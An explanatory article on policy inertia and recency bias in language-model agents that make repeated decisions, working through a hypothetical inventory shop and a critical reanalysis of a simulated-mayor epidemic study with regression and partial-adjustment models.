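# Policy inertia and recency bias in AI decision-makers

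## How a language-model agent makes the same decision again and again

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. A language-model agent combines such a model with ordinary software that gives it information and acts on its answers. Companies and researchers now use these agents for recurring decisions, such as how much stock to order each week or how strict a public-health restriction should be. Some agents manage whole businesses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports on Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

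Experiments on repeated decisions have found two tendencies, policy inertia and recency bias. Policy inertia is the influence of an agent's previous choice on its next one when the relevant facts stay the same. Recency bias is the tendency to give the newest observations more weight than the task justifies. An agent's setting is the level or option it chooses in each period, such as an order of 60 units or a restriction of 40%.

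### One decision cycle

A hypothetical shop sells a perishable product and leaves the weekly order to an agent. The shop buys each unit for one dollar, sells it for two and throws away whatever remains at the end of the week. Demand varies evenly around 75 units, and one week's demand has no bearing on the next. A leftover unit wastes a dollar and a missed sale forgoes a dollar of profit, so a manager who knew all this would order 75 every week. Operations researchers call this kind of task the newsvendor problem. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents as inventory managers, includes 20 rounds of it.

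Each week, the shop's software reads last week's demand, counting both sales and customers who left empty-handed. It then writes a prompt, the text it sends to the model, containing a description of the job, the latest figures, last week's order and perhaps some older records. The model answers in a format from which the software can extract a number, and the software orders that amount. The order changes the environment as goods fill the shelf, customers buy them or go elsewhere, and money comes in. Finally, the software saves a record of the week in memory, a store of information outside the model.

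In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) built such a cycle for an agent playing a city mayor. Each week, the prompt gives the model its role, a guiding principle, last week's case count and restriction level, and a selection of remembered weeks. The model returns a new restriction level, two forecasts and a sentence or two of reasoning, each in its own labelled field.

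*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) condenses the general cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the shop, $a_t$ is the order in week $t$, $x_t$ is the incoming demand figure, $M_t$ is the memory and $g_t$ is the goal. The function $R$ selects the records given to the model, $\pi_\theta$. The second equation updates the memory with the order, the resulting sales $o_t$ and any measure of success $r_t$, such as profit. Each week's order is therefore stored in the memory used to calculate the next one. The update $U$ can also summarise, merge or delete records, so one bad entry may distort decisions for many weeks.

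A run is one complete pass through a task, from the first decision to the last, with no memory of earlier runs. For the shop, a year of 52 weekly orders would be one run, and a second run would start again at week 1. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) uses "trajectory" for much the same thing, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions.

### How the past reaches the next decision

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. In the usual design, these weights do not change while the agent works, so the model that places the order in week 30 is identical to the one that placed it in week 1. A human shopkeeper who has ordered 60 units for months may form a habit, but repeated orders do not change the model. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) makes the same distinction between frozen knowledge in the weights and memory outside them. An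 earlier order can influence a later one only through the context or the environment.

The context is all the text that the model receives when it makes a decision, including any history. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) identifies the prompt as the main channel by which memory affects an agent's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's standard interface to its Claude models is "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short time so that the developer need not resend it, but the model still depends just as much on that text. Even the model's own earlier reasoning has to be supplied again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that when a conversation moves to a model that cannot read the earlier reasoning,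 the new model works without it.

The history also doesn't have to be true. Anthropic's interface accepts earlier answers that the model never gave, so a researcher can tell the shop's model that it ordered 90 units last week, when it really ordered 60, and see whether this changes its next order.

How an agent uses its history depends a good deal on the harness, the software around the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the harness usually selects which parts of the history to keep and how to present them, while the model determines how to use them. A model may succeed when a key observation is in its context and fail when the harness has removed it. Stan reported that Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself. Such a lapse can occur when a rule is stored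 but never included in the prompt. The harness can also produce recency bias. If the prompt contains only last week's demand, the order will probably follow last week's demand, whatever the model would have done with a full year of figures.

Past decisions also influence the agent less visibly, through the environment. Suppose that the shop's software counts only sales and misses the customers who left with nothing. The agent orders 60 units, 90 people want one, and the software records 60 sales. The next week, the agent sees that figure and orders 60 again. Deleting last week's order from the prompt would not remove its influence, because that order also capped the sales figure. In the simulated city, a restriction similarly lowers infections, so the case count that the agent reads a week later already includes part of the restriction's effect.

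### Why identical prompts give different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. For Claude a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities. This is sampling. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice under the control of a parameter called temperature. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

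$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the larger the differences between scores become. If the shop's model has a 70% chance of answering 60 and a 30% chance of answering 90 at temperature 1, and each number is a single token, ten identical prompts would produce about seven orders of 60 and three of 90. At temperature 0.5, the chance of 60 rises to about 84%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be 60 every time.

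In practice, a model can produce different completions from the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The completions differed because a busy server groups more requests together, which changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and this slightly changes the rounding. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 completions were the same.

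*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0 for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every repeat produced a new text. These figures probably overstate how often a decision would change, because they count differences in wording, and two differently worded explanations can both end in an order of 60. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

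Researchers also can't always turn the randomness down. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the model behind the simulated mayor, runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature parameter out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

In a series of decisions, one chance answer from the model can affect later ones. If the model happens to answer 90 in week 3, the memory records that order, and the week 4 prompt includes it. Zhu and colleagues note that a small divergence at one decision can spread through the rest of a run in this way. Two runs of the same shop may therefore settle at different levels, so a single run of steady orders is weak evidence about the agent. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran each version of their experiment ten times. They reused the same random seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its chance events, to make the epidemic's random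 shocks and the draws from memory reproducible, but the model's answers still varied.

### Inertia and recency in the same shop

In the earlier example, the shop's records show that the agent last ordered 60 units and that demand was 90. An agent with strong inertia orders 60 again because it repeats its own past action. An agent with strong recency bias orders 90 because it follows the latest demand figure. Both miss the best order of 75, but for unrelated reasons.

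One agent can easily do both. Suppose that its orders follow this rule on average:

next order = 15 + 0.5 × last order + 0.3 × last demand

| Last order | Last demand | Next order |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 63 |
| 60 | 90 | 72 |
| 90 | 60 | 78 |
| 90 | 90 | 87 |

Since demand is independent from week to week, the ideal order is 75 in all four histories, but the agent's orders range from 63 to 87. Raising the last order by 30 units adds 15 to the next one, and raising the last demand by 30 adds 9. The order of 72 in the second row could mislead someone judging the agent by results, because it is close to ideal only because a low previous order reduced it while a high demand figure increased it.

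People facing this task also start from a convenient number, called an anchor, and adjust from it towards a better answer. *AIM-Bench* names average demand and previous demand as the task's two natural anchors. The agent's own previous order can be another anchor. But an agent that orders 60 twice in a row has not necessarily anchored on its first order, since it may have had a fresh reason to choose 60.

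### Reading the numbers

A researcher studying the shop has its records but doesn't know the rule, and can use regression to estimate it. The usual version finds the constant and the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual orders. Each weight is called a regression coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 on last week's order means that, among weeks with the same demand figure, an extra 10 units in the last order goes with 5 more units in the next one on average. The coefficient on the agent's own last setting is called the lag coefficient. The raw sizes of coefficients are hard to compare because they depend on units. If the researcher measured demand in dozens, the 0.3 in the rule would become 3.6, even though the agent's behaviour would be the same.

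Because demand and sampling both involve chance, a fresh batch of runs would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If the estimated lag coefficient is 0.5 and its standard error is 0.05, values within two standard errors of the estimate, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, fit the records well. With a standard error of 0.4, the range would be −0.3 to 1.3, and the researcher could not rule out that last week's order is irrelevant. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many runs.

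A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true coefficient were zero. A true coefficient of zero would mean that last week's order has no link with the next one once demand is accounted for. For an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4, the p-value is about 21%, which is unremarkable. With a standard error of 0.05, it is far below 0.1%, which researchers write as p < 0.001. The p-value is not the probability that the agent is free of inertia. It is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, because with enough runs even a lag coefficient of 0.02, one extra unit for every 50 in the last order, would have a tiny p-value.

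Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Weekly orders that drift slowly, such as 60, 62, 65, 66 and then back down, have positive autocorrelation, and orders that alternate between 60 and 90 have negative autocorrelation. The shop's rule produces an autocorrelation of 0.5 between neighbouring weeks. If random sampling adds 10 units to one order, 5 of them carry over into the next week's order and 2.5 into the week after.

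A shop selling sunscreen would have autocorrelated orders in spring even if its agent never saw the previous order, because demand climbs from week to week. Autocorrelation can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Neighbouring weeks in one run resemble each other, so 52 of them may hold less independent information than 52 weeks from separate runs, and a calculation that ignores this can give too small a standard error.

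## A simulated mayor setting restrictions every week

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran their simulated mayor through 80 epidemics, each lasting a year, and used regressions to find what its weekly restrictions depended on. The strongest predictor of each week's restriction was the previous week's, which they call policy inertia. They also report that the mayor reacted consistently to the latest case count, although their coefficients point to a more complicated pattern than tightening whenever cases are high.

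### The city and its epidemic

The city has a million people, and the epidemic starts with one infected person. The simulation uses an SEIR model, a standard set of equations for how people move through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. On average, people stay exposed for four days and infectious for ten. An infectious person infects 0.2 people a day at first, so each early case leads to about two more. If nobody does anything, cases grow by roughly half every week.

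The transmission rate then depends on the mayor, the public and chance:

$$\beta = 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8G) \times b \times \epsilon$$

$G$ is the restriction as a fraction, and a full shutdown ($G = 1$) removes 80% of transmission. At the start, the mayor has to halve transmission to stop cases growing, which takes a restriction of 62.5%. The term $\epsilon$ is a random daily shock between 0.5 and 1.5.

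The remaining term, $b$, represents voluntary public caution, which differs between the experiment's two settings for the epidemic. In World 1 there is none ($b = 1$), so only the mayor can slow the disease. In World 2, $b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C)$, where $C$ is the recent number of daily cases. Public caution halves transmission at 2,000 cases a day and weakens as cases fall.

The agent makes its first decision in week 6, and the restriction is 0% until then. A run lasts 365 days and contains 48 decisions.

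### What the model reads each week

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, plays Jennifer, a pragmatic mayor in her late forties who relies on data and explains her decisions to the public. Her guiding principle is to keep the city open by default and impose restrictions only when case numbers "clearly justify them". For comparison, the prompt gives the city's average of 700 flu cases a week during flu season. It then lists the cases and restriction for last week, and for five weeks that she "particularly" remembers.

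The flu comparison is misleading because the software reports last week's cases as a daily average, but the prompt calls the figure "the number of cases" for that week. When the prompt shows 700, the city has had 4,900 cases in seven days. A model that takes the case and flu figures literally would treat this as an ordinary flu week when there are seven times as many infections. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan describe their basic agent as reactive rather than anticipatory, and this mismatch may explain some of its delay in responding.

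They print one complete answer, from week 6 of a World 2 run. The model kept the restriction at 0% because there was only one reported case and "no clear surge", and it forecast three cases whether or not it imposed restrictions.

While cases are low, the default principle gives the agent a good reason to answer 0% every week, which looks like inertia in the records. Once a restriction is in force, the principle favors reopening the city, so any restriction that lasts does so despite the instruction.

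### Which weeks come back from memory

After each decision, the software stores the week number, the restriction and a case count. The following week it draws five of these records at random, giving record $i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto e^{0.1(i-n)}$$

where $n$ is the number of records and the oldest is number 0. Each step back in time lowers a record's weight by about 10%. In week 30, with 29 records in store, a single draw has a 10% chance of picking the previous week, compared with 3.4% if every week had equal weight. The chance that it picks one of the last ten weeks is 67%, where equal weights would give 34%.

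The experiment therefore had some recency built in, since the harness always supplies last week's figures and then adds records mostly from recent weeks. The rule also affects the measurement of inertia, because last week's record can be among the five. In the week 6 prompt, the restriction for week 5 appears twice, once in the official report and once as a memory. By week 30, the previous week would still appear twice in more than 40% of prompts.

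The two sources of case counts don't quite match, either. A memory holds the cases from the first day of a week, while the official figure averages all seven days, so in a growing epidemic the remembered figure will be about a sixth lower than the official one for the same week.

### Four versions of the mayor

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested a basic agent and three modified versions in each world, running each combination ten times. One modification added a paragraph explaining that infections lead to more infections, that spread slows as people become immune, and that "stronger shutdowns mean lower future infection rates", at an economic cost. In World 1, the paragraph also says that the townspeople ignore the disease unless the government acts, but comply when it does. In World 2, it says that people become careful as cases rise and careless as they fall.

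In another modification, the software sent the same prompt ten times and imposed the mean of the ten restrictions instead of a single answer. The last version combined the paragraph with the averaging.

| Version | Total cases in World 1, compared with the basic agent | Total cases in World 2, compared with the basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic paragraph | about a third fewer | about a third fewer |
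| Average of ten answers | about a third more | slightly more |
| Both | about half | about a third fewer |

With the paragraph, the agent imposed restrictions earlier. In World 2 the average reduction in transmission was nearly the same in all four versions, so the improvement there came mostly from timing. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different system, in which a language model proposes public-health measures and a simulator trained on epidemic data tests them. A fixed rule that scaled the measures to the severity of the outbreak, at the same overall intensity as the model's, achieved only 59% of the model's reduction in hospitalisations.

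The reason the paragraph helped is less clear. It accurately described the simulation the mayor was in, including the fact that strict measures work. But its emphasis on strict measures might also have nudged the model towards them without improving its grasp of epidemics. None of the four versions had a paragraph of similar length that left out the causal account, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

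The averaging result is odder, since averaging several noisy judgements usually improves them. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one poor answer, such as lifting all restrictions, can disproportionately influence the average, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. If nine answers are 50% and one is 0%, the mean is 45%. Used alone, the 0% answer would have opened the city completely for a week.

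They also say that averaging amplified policy inertia, which is more plausible. Early in the epidemic the restriction is 0%, so random variation can only raise it. Without averaging, a single answer of 40% goes into the next prompt as last week's restriction, and an agent with inertia may then keep it. With averaging, if only one answer in ten is 40% and the others are 0%, the next prompt gives last week's restriction as 4%, which leaves the city practically open. Averaging would therefore do harm if the model tends to keep a substantial restriction but treats a tiny one as none. This explanation is a guess and needs testing.

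### What predicts the next restriction

For each world, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan pooled all 40 runs, which gave 1,920 decisions, and regressed the new restriction on what the agent had seen. A first regression used only last week's cases and restriction. A second added the averages of the recalled weeks:

$$G_w = c + \lambda G_{w-1} + \mu \bar{G}_{\text{recalled}} + \kappa C_{w-1} + \rho \bar{C}_{\text{recalled}}$$

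Here $\lambda$ is the lag coefficient, $\mu$ is the weight of the average recalled restriction, and $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are the weights of last week's cases and the average recalled cases. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The case coefficients are in units of $10^{-5}$, so a value of 1 means that 1,000 more daily cases go with a restriction 1 percentage point higher.

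| | World 1, last week only | World 1, with recalled weeks | World 2, last week only | World 2, with recalled weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's restriction | 0.791 (0.014) | 0.493 (0.026) | 0.745 (0.015) | 0.497 (0.026) |
| Average recalled restriction | | 0.376 (0.029) | | 0.333 (0.030) |
| Last week's cases | 0.17 (0.19) | 6.90 (0.65) | −1.28 (0.44) | 13.56 (1.95) |
| Average recalled cases | | −7.60 (0.66) | | −15.86 (1.97) |
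| Constant | 0.051 (0.005) | 0.043 (0.005) | 0.045 (0.004) | 0.034 (0.004) |
| Share of variation explained | 63.2% | 68.0% | 56.7% | 60.6% |

In the first column, at the same case count, a restriction 10 points higher last week goes with one 7.9 points higher this week. If inertia explained the whole coefficient, a chance rise in the restriction would take about three weeks to shrink by half. With the constant of 0.051, the fitted rule settles at a restriction of about 24%, well below the 62.5% that would have stopped the early growth. That level is an average over quiet and busy periods, but it is consistent with a mayor who often did too little.

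Adding the recalled weeks to the regression lowers the lag coefficient in World 1 from 0.791 to about 0.49. The agent still depended on its past settings at least as much as the first regression implied, because the recalled restrictions have a weight of 0.376, which brings the combined weight to 0.869. In World 2 the combined weight is 0.830, compared with 0.745 in the first regression. The lag coefficient in the first regression included some of the influence of earlier restrictions. The second regression can't fully separate the two influences either, because last week's restriction is often one of the five recalled.

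Part of the lag coefficient probably reflects circumstances that changed slowly. At the epidemic's early growth rate, reported cases don't pass the flu figure of 700 until about week 21, so for roughly the first 15 of its 48 decisions, the agent was instructed to stay open and had little reason to do anything else. Economists also find lag coefficients near 0.8 in central banks' interest-rate decisions, and *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) recounts their dispute over whether these reflect inertia or persistent shocks.

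### Whether averaging made the agent more inert

A third regression added the agent's version. In World 1, with cases, the last restriction and memories held constant, averaging without the epidemic paragraph was associated with a weekly restriction 2.1 points lower (standard error 0.8) than using neither. The restriction was 1.9 points higher with the paragraph alone and 3.3 points higher with both. In World 2, the paragraph added 3.1 points, and averaging made no clear difference.

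These weekly shifts are small, but they could explain a third more cases because they build up. Each restriction feeds into the next prompt and later into the memories. The third regression gives the last and recalled restrictions a combined weight of 0.812 in World 1. If the case figures stayed the same, a weekly shift of −2.1 points would eventually lower the restriction by 2.1 / (1 − 0.812), or about 11 points.

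These results don't test whether averaging amplified inertia. A lower restriction for any given history is a change in level, whereas greater inertia would mean a larger coefficient on last week's restriction. To test for that, the regressions would need a term multiplying last week's restriction by an indicator for averaging, so that the coefficient could differ between versions, but the published regressions have no such term. They do include an interaction between averaging and the paragraph, but it also measures only a change in level.

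The claim that the paragraph made the agent more responsive to rising cases has the same gap. The average trajectories show earlier and stronger action, which is some evidence for the claim. But the regressions give all four versions the same case coefficients, so they can't show that one version responded more strongly than another.

### Used to high cases, or watching for growth

When the regression includes only last week's cases, the agent hardly seems to tighten restrictions as cases rise. An increase of 1,000 daily cases is associated with a restriction 0.17 points higher in World 1, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 1.28 points lower in World 2. When the regression also includes the recalled weeks, last week's cases have a clearly positive coefficient, 6.90 in World 1 and 13.56 in World 2, and the recalled cases have a negative coefficient of almost the same size.

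Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan interpret the negative coefficient as a sign of "normalization or adaptation", meaning that a mayor who remembers weeks with many cases has become used to them and tolerates more. Officials and citizens may well behave like this in a long epidemic, and the interpretation is natural if the recalled cases are considered separately.

Considered together, the two coefficients suggest another reading. The case terms for World 1 can be rearranged, in the same units, as

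$$6.90\,C_{w-1} - 7.60\,\bar{C}_{\text{recalled}} = 6.90\,(C_{w-1} - \bar{C}_{\text{recalled}}) - 0.70\,\bar{C}_{\text{recalled}}$$

The effect of cases depends mostly on the difference between last week's cases and the cases the agent recalls. Suppose there were 3,000 cases a day last week. If the recalled average is 1,000, the case terms raise the restriction by about 13 points. If the recalled average is also 3,000, they lower it by about 2. If there were instead 1,000 cases a day last week and the recalled average is 3,000, they lower it by about 16. The agent tends to tighten restrictions when cases are growing and loosen them when cases are shrinking, largely regardless of how many there are.

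This would also explain why last week's figures alone gave weak results. An epidemic wave passes through 3,000 cases a day twice, and an agent that follows growth tightens restrictions on the way up and loosens them on the way down. A regression on case counts alone averages the two responses to roughly zero. The sample answer, which mentions "no clear surge", also fits this reading, though it is a single answer.

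Responding to growth in cases is quite sensible for a mayor. Three thousand cases a day and rising is a more urgent problem than 3,000 and falling, particularly in World 1, where a late fall in cases may mean that many people are already immune. Becoming used to high case numbers, however, would be a fault. Whether this coefficient is evidence of good or bad judgement therefore depends on which reading is correct.

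The regression can't show whether the mayor has become used to past levels or is comparing the current level with them to judge growth, since both produce the same equation. A mayor who is following growth should respond mostly to memories of recent weeks, because a peak five months ago reveals little about the current trend, whereas a mayor who has become hardened could be affected by the old peak as well. Separate coefficients for recent and distant memories would distinguish the two, but the published regressions use only one average.

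The agent's forecasts complicate the growth reading. In World 1, each extra case last week adds 0.97 to 1.03 cases to the forecast for the next week, depending on the regression, and the recalled cases barely affect it. With last week's cases at 3,000 a day, lowering the recalled average from 3,000 to 1,000 raises the forecast by only about 120. An agent that understood the wave to be growing should have expected far more. If the forecasts assume the new restriction, the tightening may account for the missing growth. Otherwise, the agent was responding to a trend it didn't project forward. In World 2, each extra recalled case raises the forecast by 0.13, which Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compare to the human habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind.

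These results are weaker evidence of recency bias than they first appear. An agent that followed only the newest data would have a large coefficient on last week's cases and one near zero on the cases recalled from earlier weeks. This agent gives the earlier weeks about as much weight as the latest one, with the opposite sign. The experiment also has no benchmark for how strongly a good mayor would respond to last week's figure, so it cannot show that the response was too strong.

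### How far the findings reach

The standard errors are probably too small. The 1,920 decisions in each world come from only 40 runs, and Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan don't mention clustering, which would adjust for the similarity between decisions in the same run. The lag coefficient of 0.493 would still be almost four standard errors from zero if the true standard error were five times the reported one, but the effects of the different versions are more sensitive to such a correction. The 1.9-point effect of the epidemic paragraph in World 1 would miss the usual 5% significance threshold if its standard error were a quarter larger.

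Pooling the versions could also have inflated the lag coefficient. If one version keeps restrictions high all year and another keeps them low, last week's restriction will predict this week's even when neither version has inertia. This effect appears to be small, because the lag coefficient barely changes when the third regression allows each version its own level. It falls from 0.493 to 0.485 in World 1 and from 0.497 to 0.487 in World 2. But that regression doesn't account for lasting differences between runs of the same version, which could arise if one run settled early at a high restriction.

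The shared random seed may have given all ten runs the same sequence of daily shocks. If so, the runs show only how much the model's answers vary under that one sequence, and the four agents might have ranked differently under another.

All the results also come from one model with one basic prompt. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan chose GPT-5 nano after trying GPT-4 and finding its responses inconsistent. A less consistent model might well have had a smaller lag coefficient, so this choice may have favoured a finding of inertia.

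*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compared 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that decided each day whether a simulated citizen should stay at home. In most configurations, a citizen's characteristics shifted the decision in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. A model's size, version and release date did not predict its behaviour. The mayor's lag coefficient could vary as much, so the values of 0.49 and 0.79 should not be applied to other models.

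The evidence on wording is more mixed. The dissertation found that synonyms and different names did not change the epidemic, but other small changes in wording did. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) reports large shifts in behaviour after minor changes in wording or context, and recommends simple, standardised prompts for policy work. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026), by contrast, concludes that its epidemic model was robust. In the mayor's prompt, the sentences most worth varying are the one that makes keeping the city open the default and the one that states last week's restriction.

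No one seems to have directly replicated the study on other models yet. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan presented it again in July 2026, with the same two worlds, four versions and ten runs, and again reported strong policy inertia. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) contain only an abstract.

The closest thing to a second case comes from Memon and colleagues, who cite the mayor study and tested their own system with six models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They judged policies mainly by hospitalisations and did not estimate a lag coefficient, but they compared 2,640 proposals for American states with the measures that public-health protocols would allow at the time. In 39% of all the proposals, the agent kept masking and testing in place while a wave was declining and the protocols had already narrowed the options. This could be policy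 inertia. But masks and tests cost little, so keeping them for a few more weeks could equally be caution, and an agent with no attachment to its previous choice might have proposed the same thing.

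## What policy inertia is, and what only looks like it

A restriction may outlast an epidemic wave because of policy inertia, the agent's tendency to stay near its previous setting. It may also remain because current conditions still justify it or because lifting it is risky. Economists have argued for decades about how to detect inertia in central banks' decisions, and their formula for it also suits a language-model agent.

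### Moving part of the way

Under the partial-adjustment rule, the agent moves only some of the distance from its last setting to the one that the facts call for:

$$x_t = r\,x_{t-1} + (1-r)\,x^*_t$$

Here $x_t$ is this period's setting, $x_{t-1}$ is last period's, and $x^*_t$ is the right setting given the facts. The number $r$ measures inertia. At $r = 0$ the agent goes straight to $x^*_t$, and at $r = 1$ it never changes the setting.

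Suppose a city has no restrictions when conditions start to justify a 60% restriction, and that conditions continue to justify it. The table shows what the agent would do at two values of $r$. These match the simulated mayor's lag coefficients in World 1 with and without the recalled weeks in the regression.

| Weeks since the facts changed | Restriction at r = 0.493 | Restriction at r = 0.791 |
|---|---|---|
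| 1 | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 45% | 22% |
| 4 | 56% | 37% |
| 8 | 60% | 51% |

The remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $r$ every week, so after $n$ weeks a share $r^n$ of it is left. Solving $r^n = 0.5$ gives the half-life, the time the agent takes to close half the gap:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r}$$

The half-life is about three weeks at $r = 0.791$ and about one week at $r = 0.493$. In an epidemic that grows by half every week, cases more than triple in three weeks.

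A value of $r$ means little without the length of the period. An $r$ of 0.8 per week leaves 41% of a gap after four weeks, but an $r$ of 0.8 per quarter, typical of estimates for central banks, leaves about half of it after nine months.

The target $x^*_t$ also needs care, because an agent may be aiming at the wrong setting. The rule for the shop's weekly orders, 15 + 0.5 × last order + 0.3 × last demand, is a partial-adjustment rule in disguise:

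next order = 0.5 × last order + 0.5 × (30 + 0.6 × last demand)

Each week this agent moves its order halfway from the last order towards a target of 30 + 0.6 × last demand. The target is 66 after a demand of 60 and 84 after a demand of 90, although the right order is 75 in both cases. The agent's inertia is the weight of 0.5 on its last order, and its recency bias is the target's dependence on the last demand. A regression on the shop's records would reveal the target the agent uses, which may differ from the right one.

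An agent with no inertia can produce exactly the same orders. Substituting the partial-adjustment rule into itself again and again removes the previous setting from it:

$$x_t = (1-r)\left(x^*_t + r\,x^*_{t-1} + r^2 x^*_{t-2} + \dots\right)$$

At $r = 0.5$, the latest target has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, and so on. An agent that averaged its demand records with these weights would order the same amounts as an inertial agent, even if it never saw its own past orders. Rudebusch (2006) notes in *Monetary Policy Inertia* that, for this reason, inertial and non-inertial rules cannot be logically distinguished until someone specifies which facts the target depends on.

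*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* calls such explanations observationally equivalent. They imply identical data, so a longer record of the same kind can't distinguish them. The survey also describes a 1976 result by the economist Thomas Sargent: two equations can fit equally well and differ only in which one still holds after a change of policy. The shop could make such a change by leaving last week's order out of the prompt. The inertial agent would then order differently, while the averaging agent would order as before.

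### Conditions that change slowly

A sunscreen shop gives its agent a temperature forecast each week and nothing about past orders. The agent orders in proportion to the forecast, so $x_t = b z_t$, where $z_t$ is the temperature's deviation from its average and $x_t$ is the order's deviation from its own. Warm weeks tend to follow warm weeks:

$$z_t = \varphi z_{t-1} + e_t$$

The number $\varphi$ is the temperature's autocorrelation from one week to the next, and $e_t$ is the unpredictable part of the weather. Multiplying both sides by $b$ gives

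$$x_t = \varphi x_{t-1} + b e_t$$

A researcher who has only the order records and regresses each order on the previous one will therefore estimate a lag coefficient of $\varphi$, the temperature's autocorrelation. If the autocorrelation is 0.8, the lag coefficient will be 0.8 whether the agent orders three more units per degree or thirty. But this agent has no inertia, because the previous order never enters its context.

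If the researcher adds the forecast to the regression, the coefficient on last week's order falls to zero. But if the researcher has only readings from a weather station in the next town, part of the false inertia remains, because those readings are an imperfect guide to the forecast the agent received and that order contains some of the missing information.

Using the right facts in the wrong functional form can cause the same error. A hypothetical mayor imposes a 40% restriction whenever cases exceed a threshold and otherwise keeps the city open. In a run of 48 weeks, one wave keeps cases above the threshold for 20 consecutive weeks. Of the 20 restricted weeks, 19 are followed by another. Excluding the final week, 27 weeks have no restriction, and only one of them is followed by a restricted week. The lag coefficient is the difference between these two rates, 0.95 − 0.04, or about 0.91,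 even though the mayor ignores the previous setting. Adding cases to the regression as a linear term would usually remove only part of the coefficient, because the restriction jumps from zero to 40% at the threshold.

Researchers who study language-model agents have an advantage over economists here because they can save the whole context at every decision, so they know each fact the model received. But they don't know how the model used those facts, and they could easily miss a threshold like this one.

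### Runs that differ from one another

People who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year. The economist James Heckman called this true state dependence if unemployment itself harms people's prospects, for instance by eroding their skills, and spurious state dependence if some people have worse prospects every year for reasons missing from the data.

Agents can show the same spurious pattern. Suppose that half of the shop's runs hover around 60 units and the other half around 90, and that orders within each run vary at random with a standard deviation of 10. Last week's order has no influence on the next. In the pooled records, high orders nevertheless follow high orders, and the lag coefficient equals the share of the total variance that comes from the differences between runs:

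$$\frac{15^2}{15^2 + 10^2} = \frac{225}{325} \approx 0.69$$

If the researcher had told half of the agents to be cautious and the other half to be bold, the dependence would clearly be spurious. The case is harder to judge when every run begins with the same prompt. Unlike people in a study, these runs do not differ at the start, so a lasting difference must come from something that happened during the run. One shop may have had heavy demand for months, in which case the dependence is again spurious. Or the model may have happened to answer 90 in week 1 and then kept repeating the figure in its records. In that case inertia created the difference between the runs, and a statistical correction that removed each run's average level would also remove some of the inertia.

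### Good reasons to change slowly

Some agents should give weight to their last setting. A supplier may charge for every change to a standing order, and a public that faces new rules each week may stop following them. Suppose that an agent dislikes both missing its target and changing its setting, and chooses $x_t$ to minimise

$$(x_t - x^*_t)^2 + c\,(x_t - x_{t-1})^2$$

where $c$ is the cost of a change relative to that of an equally large miss. The best choice is the partial-adjustment rule with

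$$r = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This agent has real inertia, because its previous setting influences the next one, but it is not biased. Under the formula, an $r$ of 0.5 is right if changing a restriction by ten points is as bad as having it ten points wrong, while an $r$ of 0.8 is right only if the change is four times as bad as the error.

Rudebusch doubts that central banks face such costs. In September 1992 the Swedish central bank raised its interest rate from 20% to 500% within a week to defend the currency, so large changes are at least possible. In a model of the American economy where the public does not look ahead, he found it hard to justify an $r$ above 0.2 or 0.3, even with a penalty on changes in the rate.

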